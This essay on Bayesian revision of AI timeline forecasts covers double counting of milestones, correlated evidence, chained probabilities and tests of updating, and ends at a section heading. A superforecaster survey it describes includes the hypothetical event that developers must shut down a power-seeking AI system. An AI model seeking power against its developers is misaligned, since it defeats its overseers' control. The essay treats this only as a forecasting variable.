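The day after OpenAI's announcement, people on LessWrong argued about whether it was news. Cole Wyeth called the headline result "not an update for anyone paying attention". Garrett Baker replied that expecting the result eventually didn't mean expecting it now, or from OpenAI. He had thought Google DeepMind would achieve it first.

Someone who claims to have expected a milestone can be asked whether they had already moved their main forecast. By Christiano's numbers, an 80% chance of gold implies a 36.7% chance of transformative AI by 2040. A forecaster who was 80% sure of gold but still had 25% for 2040 had not included the expected medal in that forecast, so they still needed to make the whole move from 25% to 40%.

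Someone whose forecast had moved to 36.7% should also have been prepared to lower it by 13 points if no gold came. Anyone who would also have left their forecast unchanged after a failure didn't think the contest mattered much, which is different from having expected the gold.

Progress in a year that included an olympiad gold could still fall short of a demanding forecast. A month after the medals, Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

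### When the test gets easier

The 80% calculation assumed that gold had become more likely because AI had improved. If gold became more likely only because the contest was easy, the forecast for transformative AI shouldn't move.

Take the forecaster who, just before the result, gave gold 40% and transformative AI 30.2%. Suppose they then read the problems, saw that five were fairly easy, and raised the chance of gold to 80%. They have learned nothing about AI, so the forecast for 2040 stays at 30.2%. If a failure would still lower it to 23.7%, gold can now raise it only to 31.8%, because the two outcomes must average 30.2%. The remaining factor on the odds falls from 1.54 to 1.08. (Failing an easy contest would probably be worse news than failing an ordinary one, which would leave slightly more room for a rise.)

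Epoch AI gives two reasons for a small revision. The first is double counting, since AI's earlier successes should already have raised the forecast. The second is a separate point, that the medal was weaker evidence because the problems were easy.

Before the contest, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI gave a 5% chance that a large language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or show real creativity. Both companies' models solved problem 3. An event given a 5% chance would normally call for a large revision, but this problem 3 was unusually easy. More than 15% of the human contestants solved it, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years. A commenter on LessWrong put the chance of a problem 3 this easy at about 8%, so much of the surprise came from the choice of problems.

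Some of the surprise did come from AI. Burnham had given the specialised AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold. He had expected less of general language models, giving a 60% chance that at least one would solve three problems. After the contest, he wrote that he hadn't expected these models to improve at proofs so soon. A forecaster who had recorded only "AI wins gold" would have missed that an unexpected kind of system had won a fairly predictable medal.

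### Trend lines that already include the milestone

Forecasters can also count progress twice by fitting a trend to it and then adding a factor for a milestone on the same trend.

Suppose a forecaster expects AI's time horizon to double every 6 months and treats the second doubling from now as a milestone. The milestone arrives after 8 months instead of 12. Refitting the trend to those 8 months gives a doubling time of 4 months, so a target event eight doublings after the milestone is 32 months away instead of 48. Keeping the old trend and multiplying the remaining time by two thirds, because the milestone took two thirds of the expected time, also gives 32 months. Doing both counts the early arrival twice and gives about 21 months. In practice, a refit also gives weight to older data, so it would change the date by less, but multiplying by two thirds as well would still repeat part of that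 change.

The olympiad result was roughly on trend. In *thebayesian's shortform* on LessWrong, thebayesian (2025) was surprised that an ordinary reasoning model could win gold. In reply, a commenter compared the result with METR's time horizons. OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier, could complete 20-minute tasks with 80% reliability. The commenter added six months for the delay between building a model and releasing it, and allowed three doublings in those nine months, partly because mathematics is easy to check. This gave a horizon of 160 minutes. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so the commenter concluded that the gold "wasn't much of a surprise at all".

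Three doublings in nine months is a generous assumption. At the 135-day doubling time Greenblatt reported for 2025, there would have been about two, giving roughly 80 minutes, a little less than needed. The commenter also made the calculation after seeing the result, when it is easy to choose assumptions that fit. Still, anyone whose timeline depended on METR's trend had already allowed for something close to an olympiad gold, and should have revised that timeline only slightly because of the medal.

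A result that is exactly on trend is still some evidence that the trend will continue. Greenblatt made this point about 2025, when progress at or slightly above the trend was evidence against AI levelling off soon after GPT-4. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the trend will continue and a 20% chance that it is about to stall. The next milestone has a 90% chance of arriving on time in the first case and 20% in the second. Its arrival on time raises the probability that the trend will continue from 80% to about 95%. The forecaster should put more weight on the trend's date but keep the same doubling time. A milestone in an area the trend doesn't cover can be stronger evidence. For example, METR's tasks are mostly software work, and progress on them might not have extended to written proofs.

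### Forecasts made after the early signs

Combining a factor from one year with a forecast from another is risky, even if both come from the same person. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano gave a 40% chance that by 2040 there would be AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture much of a star's energy. That is arguably a higher bar than transformative AI. His forecast had already reached the level he had expected a gold to justify, two years before any AI won one.

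A reader who cited the 2022 plan in July 2025 and doubled the odds of that 40% would have got 57%. Whether this counts any evidence twice depends on why the forecast had risen. Christiano said that the 40% was several months old and probably predated GPT-4. He reached 60% while reasoning aloud, and didn't know which figure he would endorse on reflection. If improvements in language models had raised his forecast, they had presumably made an olympiad gold more likely too. But the median forecast in mid-2023 still put the first gold in 2028, so a gold by 2025 would still have been informative. Only Christiano could work out how much of the doubling still applied, by giving a new pair of conditional forecasts.

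By 2025 he had already noticed much of the surprise. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, written before the contest, he said that public progress in mathematics over four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He also said that his first guess in 2021 had been much lower than 8%, and that he had raised it within a week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. He was correcting a mistake about the milestone, since no AI had improved in that week. Such a correction is not by itself a reason to change the forecast of transformative AI.

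Many forecasters had moved further than Christiano. Mowshowitz noted after the medals that many people were far above 40% for 2040, and that some gave 40% for dates like 2029. These forecasters can't use a factor meant for someone at 25% in 2022 to decide how far to move.

### Hearing the same news again

Forecasters often hear about the same result several times. OpenAI announced its math olympiad gold on a Saturday, and Google announced its own on the Monday. The mathematician Daniel Litt said in Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that basically every frontier model has since reached gold on the most recent olympiad. A forecaster who applied a separate factor for each announcement would count the same evidence repeatedly and soon become far too confident.

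Google's announcement contained some new information. OpenAI had hired former medallists to grade its proofs, but the olympiad's own graders had marked Google's, which removed most of the remaining doubt that an AI had really won gold. For a forecaster who was already 93% sure it had, this multiplies the odds by 1.05.

Commentary is usually even weaker evidence. Someone might revise after the announcement, again after an excited essay about it, and a third time after a worried conversation with a colleague, even though they learned only that AI scored 35 points. How much the essay adds depends on how likely it was to appear, given the result, if transformative AI is near and if it isn't. If those probabilities were 95% and 90%, the essay multiplies the odds that transformative AI is near by less than 1.06. One sceptic on LessWrong applied similar reasoning to OpenAI, writing that the company's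 excitement "isn't very credible evidence" that its methods would work outside mathematics.

A commentator may also supply a fact that the forecaster lacked, such as Chen's difficulty ratings. The forecaster should then redo the original revision with that fact included, because a separate revision for the article would leave the first one uncorrected.

### Recording the milestone's probability

Forecasters can avoid most of these errors by recording three numbers next to the main forecast: the current chance of reaching the milestone, the forecast for the target event if the milestone is reached, and the forecast if it is missed. By the averaging rule, these three numbers determine what the main forecast should be. The table shows an invented record for a target event by 2035 and a milestone due by the end of 2027.

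| Date | Chance of the milestone | Forecast now | If reached | If missed | Factor left on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 60% | 45% | 55% | 30% | 1.49 |
| July 2027 | 90% | 52.5% | 55% | 30% | 1.11 |

The last column comes from a simple division:

remaining factor = odds if the milestone is reached / odds now

If the milestone occurs in August, the forecaster moves to 55%. Multiplying July's odds by January's factor of 1.49 would have given 62%.

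The forecaster can also use the record to find mistakes. Suppose the chance of the milestone rises to 90% but the main forecast is still 45% in July. Either the forecaster forgot to revise the main forecast, or the milestone became easier without AI improving, in which case the 55% conditional forecast is too high. If the main forecast has instead risen to 60% because of unrelated news, both conditional forecasts are out of date. The forecaster should settle these questions before the result arrives, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose whichever answer supports the revision they prefer.

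Most published timelines have no such record. A reader can sometimes reconstruct one from a prediction market's price on the day of the forecast, as in the olympiad example, if the market's rules match the milestone and the forecaster would have agreed with the price. Otherwise the reader can't tell how much of the factor is left, and it is safer to set it aside and ask the forecaster for a new probability that takes the result into account.

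## Correlated milestones: several events with one cause

When AI reaches several milestones within a few months, a forecaster can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios. Multiplying works only if, within each timeline, reaching one milestone leaves the chances of the others unchanged. Milestones with a common cause don't meet this condition, because the first is evidence that the cause is present, which makes the next more likely in both fast and slow timelines.

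The correct rule judges each milestone in light of the earlier ones:

joint ratio = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first × ratio for the third, given the first two

### One training method, three milestones

Suppose the target event arrives by 2035 in a fast world and later or never in a slow one. The forecaster initially gives the fast world a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. AI companies are trying a new training method, which has a 60% chance of working in the fast world and a 20% chance in the slow one. AI's chance of reaching each of three milestones this year, such as records in mathematics, programming and biology, is 90% if the method works and 10% if it doesn't.

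In the fast world, the chance of reaching any one milestone is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%. In the slow world it is 26%, so each milestone alone has a likelihood ratio of 2.23. Multiplying three such ratios gives 11.1. But the chance of reaching all three is 0.6 × 0.9³ + 0.4 × 0.1³, or 43.8%, in the fast world and 14.7% in the slow one, so the joint ratio is 2.99.

| Milestones reached | Ratios multiplied | True joint ratio | Factor added by the latest | Fast world, if multiplied | Fast world, correctly |
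|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.23 | 2.23 | 2.23 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 4.98 | 2.88 | 1.29 | 55% | 42% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 2.99 | 1.04 | 74% | 43% |

The joint ratio can never exceed 3, however many of these milestones AI reaches. The milestones are evidence for the fast world only because they suggest that the method works, and even certainty that it works would give a ratio of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. After two milestones the forecaster is already 97% sure that the method works, so the third adds almost no evidence. Multiplying the separate ratios also overstates the evidence from missed milestones. If AI misses all three, multiplying divides the odds of the fast world by 5.5, when the forecaster should only halve them.

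A milestone with a separate cause keeps its full ratio. Suppose a fourth milestone, about the cost of chips, also has a ratio of 2.23 but does not depend on the training method. Reaching it raises the probability of the fast world from 43% to 62%, whereas the second and third milestones together added only 7 percentage points.

### An unknown pace shared by all milestones

Often nobody can name the common cause. Milestones may arrive quickly just because AI is improving faster than the forecaster thought. A simple model treats them as random events with one unknown average rate, and describes the forecaster's uncertainty about that rate with a gamma distribution. This has two settings, a shape *a* and a length of time *b*, and the expected rate is *a/b*. After *n* milestones in *t* years, the expected rate becomes

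(a + n) / (b + t)

Each milestone adds 1 to the numerator. If the shape is 1, three milestones raise the numerator from 1 to 2, 3 and then 4, multiplying the expected rate by 2, 3/2 and 4/3. Together they multiply it by 4, whereas three doublings would multiply it by 8. Meanwhile, the denominator grows as time passes, which lowers the expected rate.

Suppose a forecaster expects two milestones a year, with a shape of 1 and *b* equal to half a year. Three milestones then arrive in six months. The new expected rate is 4 / 1, or four a year, which is between the original estimate of two and the observed rate of six. A more confident forecaster who also expected two a year might use a shape of 4 and *b* equal to two years. The same three milestones would raise that forecaster's estimate only to 2.8 a year. The shape plays the same role as the "virtual successes" in Davidson's forecast of AGI.

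Unlike the joint ratio in the first model, the expected rate has no ceiling, because progress could always turn out to be faster. But these factors multiply the expected rate of milestones, and they apply to the target event's hazard rate only if that event depends on the same pace of progress.

### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

Treating the mathematics results of autumn 2026 as separate evidence could change a forecast enormously, because they came so close together. In September, OpenAI's AI settled the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. On 6 October, the company released papers on 372 more open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that all of these results came from one internal model. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems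 take to solve. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced its refutation together with results in quantum field theory and harmonic analysis (the mathematics of waves). In November, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem.

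Counting only the successes in the October release can greatly overstate the evidence for a fast world. If each of the 372 results multiplied the odds of a fast world by 1.01, together they would multiply those odds by about 40. But *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, so a forecaster who counts the successes must also count more than 3,600 failures. If AI in the slow world had a 9.3% chance of solving each problem, which matches the share actually solved, and AI in the fast world had a chance 1% higher in relative terms, the failures would cancel the whole factor of 40.

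Some of the papers also depend on one another. One shows that no general procedure can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that this proof uses two other new results from the same release, so a mistake in either could undo it.

Someone who already knew about Navier–Stokes could still learn from the October release that the model's ability was broad and took little computation to use. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive public service. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to a single AI agent.

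Both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, independently of OpenAI. The recent progress therefore can't have come only from something that only OpenAI had. The timing also points to a common cause, because two companies with unrelated chances of success would have been unlikely to solve the same long-standing problem within the same month, and then to do much the same with Valiant's conjecture. Part of the coincidence may come from rivals choosing the same famous targets. In either case, the second proof of a theorem adds much less evidence than the first.

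The Riemann hypothesis was a harder target, and earlier results had not made its proof seem close. Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that only days beforehand, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that someone would settle it in 2035. Those forecasters already knew what had happened in October. Humans also played a larger role, since Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks.

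A forecaster who started at 20% and gave six of these results a ratio of 2 each would end at 94%. Another who also started at 20% might give Navier–Stokes a ratio of 2, the breadth of the October release 1.2, the second company 1.1, the Riemann hypothesis 1.3, and the other two results 1, which leaves the forecast unchanged. That forecaster would end at 46%. The ratios are invented, but most of the gap arises because the first forecaster judged each result as if the others had not happened.

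The results also share a limitation, because people can check a proof completely but can't check most work in the economy that way. Häggström argues that mathematical ability nevertheless has much in common with the ability to do AI research, as do programming and cybersecurity, where AI has also advanced greatly in the past year. If he is right, the results are good evidence about AI research, but the advances in programming and cybersecurity had already provided some of that evidence. If mathematics is a separate ability, the results overlap less with earlier evidence but are also less relevant to AI research.

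Some people have suggested instead that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than anyone thought. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, accepted this but replied that much more efficient AI algorithms might also be easier to find than expected. His reply is persuasive if the two kinds of problem look hard for the same reason, such as a lack of people able to search through many unusual combinations of ideas. If mathematicians just misjudged one problem, their mistake has little bearing on AI research.

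### Grouping milestones or shrinking their ratios

The simplest remedy is to treat milestones with the same cause as one milestone. In the worked example, the forecaster could define a single milestone as reaching at least two of the three, with a likelihood ratio of 2.74 if AI reaches it and 0.52 if not. This preserves most of the information in the full calculation. Deciding which milestones belong together is difficult. If the biology record came from a different method, grouping it with the others would discard separate evidence. The forecaster should also choose the groups beforehand, because after a run of successes a sceptic will be tempted to put all the milestones in one group and an enthusiast will be tempted to count each one separately.

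Another remedy keeps the milestones separate but raises each ratio to a power below one, which moves it closer to 1. Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview people from the same village, whose answers tend to be alike. Their usual correction suggests the power

1 / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where *n* is the number of milestones and *r* is the correlation between them within each world. In the worked example *r* is about 0.6, so the power for three milestones is 0.45. Raising 11.1 to that power gives 2.99, almost exactly the right answer.

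The rule works less well for longer lists. With ten milestones it gives a joint ratio of 3.5, which is above the true limit of 3. The power also has to change every time AI reaches another milestone. A forecaster who applied a power of 0.45 to the first success alone would get a ratio of 1.4 instead of 2.23. The biggest problem is that nobody can measure *r* for events that happen once, so the power is another judgment that few readers will find easy to question.

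### Using a single capability index

A forecaster can also replace the list of milestones with one measure of ability and revise the forecast only when that measure departs from its expected path. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the AI Futures Model already uses, can be that measure. Five new records from one strong model would then appear as one rise in the index instead of five events.

How much each extra benchmark adds depends on how closely the scores move together. Suppose one general ability is the only thing that benchmarks have in common, and that the correlation between any two of them is *r*. The share of the differences in general ability that *n* benchmarks can account for is then

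nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If *r* is 0.7 (an invented figure), one benchmark accounts for 70%, two for 82%, three for 88% and twenty for 98%. A forecaster who has seen two results learns little more about general ability from a third. If *r* is 0.3, one benchmark accounts for 30% and three for 56%, so later results remain useful for longer.

An index can hide a surprise that matters in only one field. Measures of progress can diverge widely, as revenue and software benchmarks did in the grading of *AI 2027*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would change the index only if the same model also did better on the tests the index includes. A forecaster who cares mainly about AI research may therefore want an index built from tasks close to that work, even if it includes fewer tasks. To turn the index into a forecast, the forecaster must still judge how probable a given score would be in fast and slow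 timelines.

### Asking about whole combinations

The most direct remedy is to ask people about combinations of events. After the survey of single questions in the conditional trees study, McCaslin and colleagues did this with seven superforecasters between February and May 2024. They chose four events:

- by 2030, AI systems deprive many people of basic freedoms
- by 2030, experts judge that pathogens able to cause human extinction are possible and will soon be practical to make
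- by 2050, AI unintentionally kills more than a million people, and the world's response does little to reduce the danger
- by 2050, developers have to shut down an expensive AI system that has been seeking power

Four yes-or-no events have 16 combinations. For each combination, every forecaster estimated its probability and the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 if it occurred. The researchers made sure that the 16 probabilities added up to 100% and showed each forecaster the overall chance of extinction that their answers implied.

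| What happens | Average chance of extinction, compared with 0.94% at the start |
|---|---|
| None of the four events | 0.3 times |
| Both the pathogen event and the mass deaths, whatever happens with the other two | 6.6 times |
| All four events | 10.7 times |

In the earlier survey, the average factors for the four events considered separately were 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. Their product is about 1,400. Multiplying even that survey's lower starting estimate of 0.25% by this product would give a chance of extinction above 350%. The estimate in the combined survey was about 10%.

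The two surveys aren't directly comparable, so correlation can't explain the whole gap. Each single factor was the average of individual people's factors, and one person's hundredfold factor dominated the first average. For the combinations, the researchers averaged everyone's probabilities first and then calculated the factor. This gives more weight to people with high estimates, such as the one of the seven who put extinction at 4.2%. A cleaner test would be to ask the same people for single and combined factors in one session and compare them person by person.

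Asking about combinations soon becomes impractical as the number of milestones grows. Ten milestones have 1,024 combinations, and most people would struggle to distinguish between those that differ by only one milestone. McCaslin and colleagues considered even 16 combinations so demanding that they gave the survey to the superforecasters but not the AI experts. A forecaster with many milestones can reduce the work by grouping those with an obvious common cause and asking about combinations of the groups.

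### Cross-impact analysis

Technology forecasters in the 1960s tried to avoid estimating every combination of events by asking about pairs. Gordon and Helmer developed the idea, and Gordon and Hayward published early experiments with it in 1968. In *cross-impact analysis*, experts first give each event an initial probability, then fill in a matrix of how each event would change the chances of every other if it happened. A computer picks an event at random, uses its probability to decide whether it happens, and adjusts the probabilities of the others using the matrix. It continues until it has decided every event, then repeats the whole process many times. The share of runs in which an event happens becomes its revised probability.

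The method is attractive because ten events need only 90 judgments about pairs. The main criticism is that an expert's answers usually contradict one another. Suppose an expert gives event A a 40% chance and event B a 50% chance, and says that A would raise B to 80%. The chance of both is then 32%, so B must raise A to 64%, and B must have a 30% chance if A doesn't happen. An expert who estimates each probability separately is unlikely to give those figures, but the simulation will still produce an answer.

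The initial probabilities are also ambiguous. If the experts had already allowed for the influence of the other events, a consistent simulation should return the probabilities they started with, and any change is a sign of inconsistent answers rather than new information about the future. If the experts had ignored the other events, it is unclear what their initial probabilities meant.

Even consistent pairs can mislead when events share a cause. In the worked example, each milestone has an overall chance of 32%. Reaching the first raises the chance of the second to 72%, which multiplies its odds by 5.4. If the simulation applies the same factor again after the second milestone, it gives the third a 93% chance. The correct figure is 88%, because the first milestone had already made the training method likely. Adding the method to the matrix as a separate event would fix this, if the forecaster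 knows the common cause.

### The opposite error in a chain of required steps

Forecasters who overlook a common cause treat several successes as stronger evidence than they are. They also underestimate the chance that all the milestones will be reached. In the worked example, multiplying the three chances of 32% gives a 3.4% chance of reaching all the milestones, but the true chance is 20%.

Forecasts that multiply a series of required steps risk this second error. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable human work by 2043, at human cost or less, below 1%. They entered the paper in a contest whose judges put the chance between about 10% and 45%.

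| What has to happen by 2043, given the steps above | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
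| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that a product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be small, and they answered two obvious objections. To the objection that such a chain leaves out other routes to the same result, they replied that their steps were general enough to cover different algorithms and timelines, though they did assume that the AI would run on conventional computer chips. To the objection that people forget to adjust the later probabilities, they replied that they had assumed far faster construction of chip factories and power plants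 than they otherwise would have, and also higher risks of war and regulation, since advanced AI would alarm governments. Dependence between steps can therefore lower the overall probability as well as raise it.

It is still doubtful whether the two forecasters adjusted enough. They based the 16% for running costs on the computing power of the human brain and on trends in hardware. But if researchers have already found the right algorithms and a way for AI to learn faster than humans, they have probably made better progress on algorithms than expected, which could reduce the computing power needed. AI might also help to design the chips and robots, although the forecasters doubted that it would speed up hardware much. If a reader raises the chances for running costs, robots and production to 50%, 80% and 70%, the total rises from 0.4% to 2.5%, over six times as high but still well below the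 judges' range. To reach 10%, the ten steps would need to average about 79%.

The last step is a small example of a missing adjustment. The 95% comes from assuming one severe depression every 200 years, with a 50% chance that it delays AI for long enough. Wars and pandemics can cause depressions, so a world that has avoided both should face a lower risk of depression. The mistake hardly matters here, because even 100% would raise the total only from 0.40% to 0.42%.

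The chain also limits how far news about one or two steps can move the forecast. If the mathematics results of 2026 had convinced someone that the first two steps were certain, the total would be multiplied by 1 / (0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.2, and reach 1.7%. A larger revision would require a reason to think that the same progress also makes AI cheaper to run or robots easier to build. Someone who believes in a strong common cause has such a reason and should raise the probabilities of several steps at once.

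### Three methods that gave the same date

Forecasting methods may also agree because of a shared cause. In August 2026, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the AI Futures Model's three anchors (programmers' speed-up, METR's time horizon and company revenue) gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder.

The three anchors use staff surveys, timed tasks and company accounts, which are unlikely to share the same measurement errors. But all three feed into one model, with the same assumptions about growth in computing power and about how AI speeds up research, and one person guessed all the thresholds. Someone who already expects an Automated Coder in late 2027 may choose a revenue threshold that seems plausible because it matches what a company would earn by then, without noticing why. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously favoured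 inputs that confirmed their views, although they had mostly avoided looking at the results first. The comparison with *AI 2027* gave a similar date, but it was not a fully separate check because it also includes revenue and the speed-up from AI.

Suppose each method alone has a typical error of one year. If the errors were independent, the average of the three dates would have a typical error of 0.58 years. If the errors had a correlation of 0.7, the average's typical error would be 0.89 years, so the agreement would justify only slightly more confidence. The agreement also did not indicate that METR's November report would fit the model so badly.

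The project's weighted average doesn't treat the three methods as independent evidence, so adding methods can't by itself make the forecast more certain. Only Kokotajlo's extra confidence depends on their independence. He could test that independence by changing a shared input, such as the growth of computing power, and seeing whether all three dates move together. A stronger test would be to give each anchor to a different forecaster, who would set its threshold and the model's other inputs before seeing anyone else's date.

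## Testing revisions against what happened

The earlier forecaster gives advanced AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if a milestone occurs this year, and 35% if it does not. If the milestone occurs and advanced AI arrives in 2029, the 60% looks good, but the 35% remains untested because nobody can observe the world without the milestone. A second forecaster who considered the milestone irrelevant, and gave 60% either way, would get the same score.

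A large collection of such forecasts could distinguish the two. If the first forecaster is right, the target event should happen in about 60% of the cases where the milestone occurred and 35% of the cases where it did not. With around 30 independent cases of each kind, that gap would reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. But timeline forecasters have only one target event, and it may be years away. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The available tests therefore use the revisions themselves or the dates of milestones that have already occurred.

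### Comparing movement with lost uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) propose a test that doesn't require knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. If p is the forecaster's probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, they measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when the answer is certain. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. If a forecaster starts from sound probabilities and follows Bayes' theorem, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

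Their simplest example is a forecast that two coin tosses will both come up heads, which starts at 25%.

| Tosses | Forecast at the start, after one toss and after two | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875. The starting uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, also 0.1875, and it falls to zero by the end.

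The rule follows from a little algebra. For one revision from p to p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

Since the possible values of p′ must average to p, the right-hand side averages to zero. It is positive whenever a forecast moves towards 50%, so the test detects forecasters whose forecasts move that way too often.

### Why one forecaster's record proves little

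A faultless forecaster who sees heads and then tails has a movement of 0.3125, well above the average. A single milestone can also make a faultless forecaster look wrong. In the earlier example with three timelines, reaching the milestone raises the probability of a short timeline from 20% to 44%. Movement is 0.06, but uncertainty rises by 0.09 because the new forecast is closer to 50%, so the forecaster looks too jumpy. If the milestone does not occur, the probability drops to 6%. Movement is then only 0.02 while uncertainty falls by 0.10, so the forecaster looks too sluggish. When the two outcomes are weighted by their probabilities, movement and the fall in uncertainty both average 0.034.

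Only an extremely erratic record could fail the test by itself. For a question that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a sound forecaster has less than a 5% chance of a total movement (the sum of squared changes) above about 2.1, and they suspect the true limit is near 1.3. Even 1.3 would take 33 swings of 20 points each. A single record can never show that a forecaster reacted too little, because a sound forecast can climb from 50% to certainty in small steps with almost no total movement. In Augenblick and Rabin's example, a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, so each day without one raises his chances slightly.

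As a rule of thumb, they recommend the test only when total movement is at least 3. A question that starts at 50% produces 0.25 of movement on average before it is settled, so a timeline forecaster would need about 12 such questions, or about 19 that start at 20%.

The forecasts must also be probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that a sound forecaster could produce almost any sequence of expected values, because a small chance of a very distant date can shift the average a lot. Lists of median dates, the usual published record, don't work either, because medians don't obey the averaging rule.

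Researchers applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71 among those who forecast most often. On Betfair, a betting exchange, prices for sports matches moved only about 5% too much, and about 1% after the researchers removed very small trades. The volunteers were paid for taking part but not for accuracy, so people with money at stake may behave differently.

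Excess movement doesn't always mean overreaction. Suppose a forecaster's probability of advanced AI by 2035 rises from 10% to 20%, 30% and then 40% over three years. The movement is only 0.03, but uncertainty has risen by 0.15, so the excess is 0.18. If many forecasters show the same pattern, they probably started too low or reacted too little to each piece of news. To distinguish this from overreaction, a researcher using Augenblick and Rabin's statistic would also need to check whether the revisions tend to go in one direction.

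### Can anyone pick the events that matter?

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can tell in advance which events will move a forecast. It used 293 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, excluding sports, cryptocurrency and weather. For each question, eight models read up to ten news articles and proposed one yes-or-no event that would be decided within a 30-day window. Another model then looked up what happened and when the answer became public. The researchers scored the proposal by comparing the market's average price in the 24 hours before that time with the average in the 24 hours after, using the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as the conditional trees study.

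Dai and colleagues also see only the branch that happened. If police arrest a suspect, the researchers see how the price responds to the arrest but not how it would have responded to a month without one. They also don't know how likely the arrest was. One score is therefore a poor estimate of that event's value of information. But over many events, each branch occurs about as often as its probability implies, so the average score estimates the average value.

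The last column below converts each score into the size of move it would represent in a market priced at 50%.

| How the moment was chosen | Average score in bits | Equivalent move from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The best hour, picked with hindsight | 0.129 | 21 points |
| By Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 7 points |
| By Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 7 points |
| By GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 7 points |
| At random | 0.007 | 5 points |

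The other five models did not do significantly better than random timing. Even the results for the top three are fairly weak, because the researchers did not correct them for testing eight models at once. Stronger models released since then would probably do better, because the eight models' scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

No people took part, so the study can't show that people choose milestones badly. The models' task was also harder in some ways than a timeline forecaster's, because they had one guess and one month, while a forecaster can list several milestones and wait years for them. Some of the measured price movement was unrelated to the proposed event, because other news can arrive in the same 48 hours. The random baseline roughly indicates how much prices move anyway.

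The study's most useful lesson for people is that a milestone's wording can change how much a forecast appears to move when the milestone is reached. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one market asked whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed asking whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect. DeepSeek-V3.1 proposed a similar question that required a suspect to be both arrested and charged. Police arrested two people on 25 October, and the price moved enough to score 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later and scored only 0.002 bits, because traders had already reacted to the arrests. Similarly, in the case of the 2025 olympiad gold, OpenAI's announcement moved the market far more than the later confirmation did. Anyone who measures a forecast just before and just after a milestone's official date may conclude that the milestone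 hardly mattered, when most of the revision came earlier.

An event can also move a forecast without making it more accurate. Dai and colleagues told three other models how the proposed events had turned out and asked them to forecast the original questions. With the events Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed, the average squared error fell from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's events helped much less, although they had moved prices nearly as far. Many of them were public announcements or statements of intent, which traders can react to even when they reveal little about the outcome.

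### Forecasts before and after the Riemann proof

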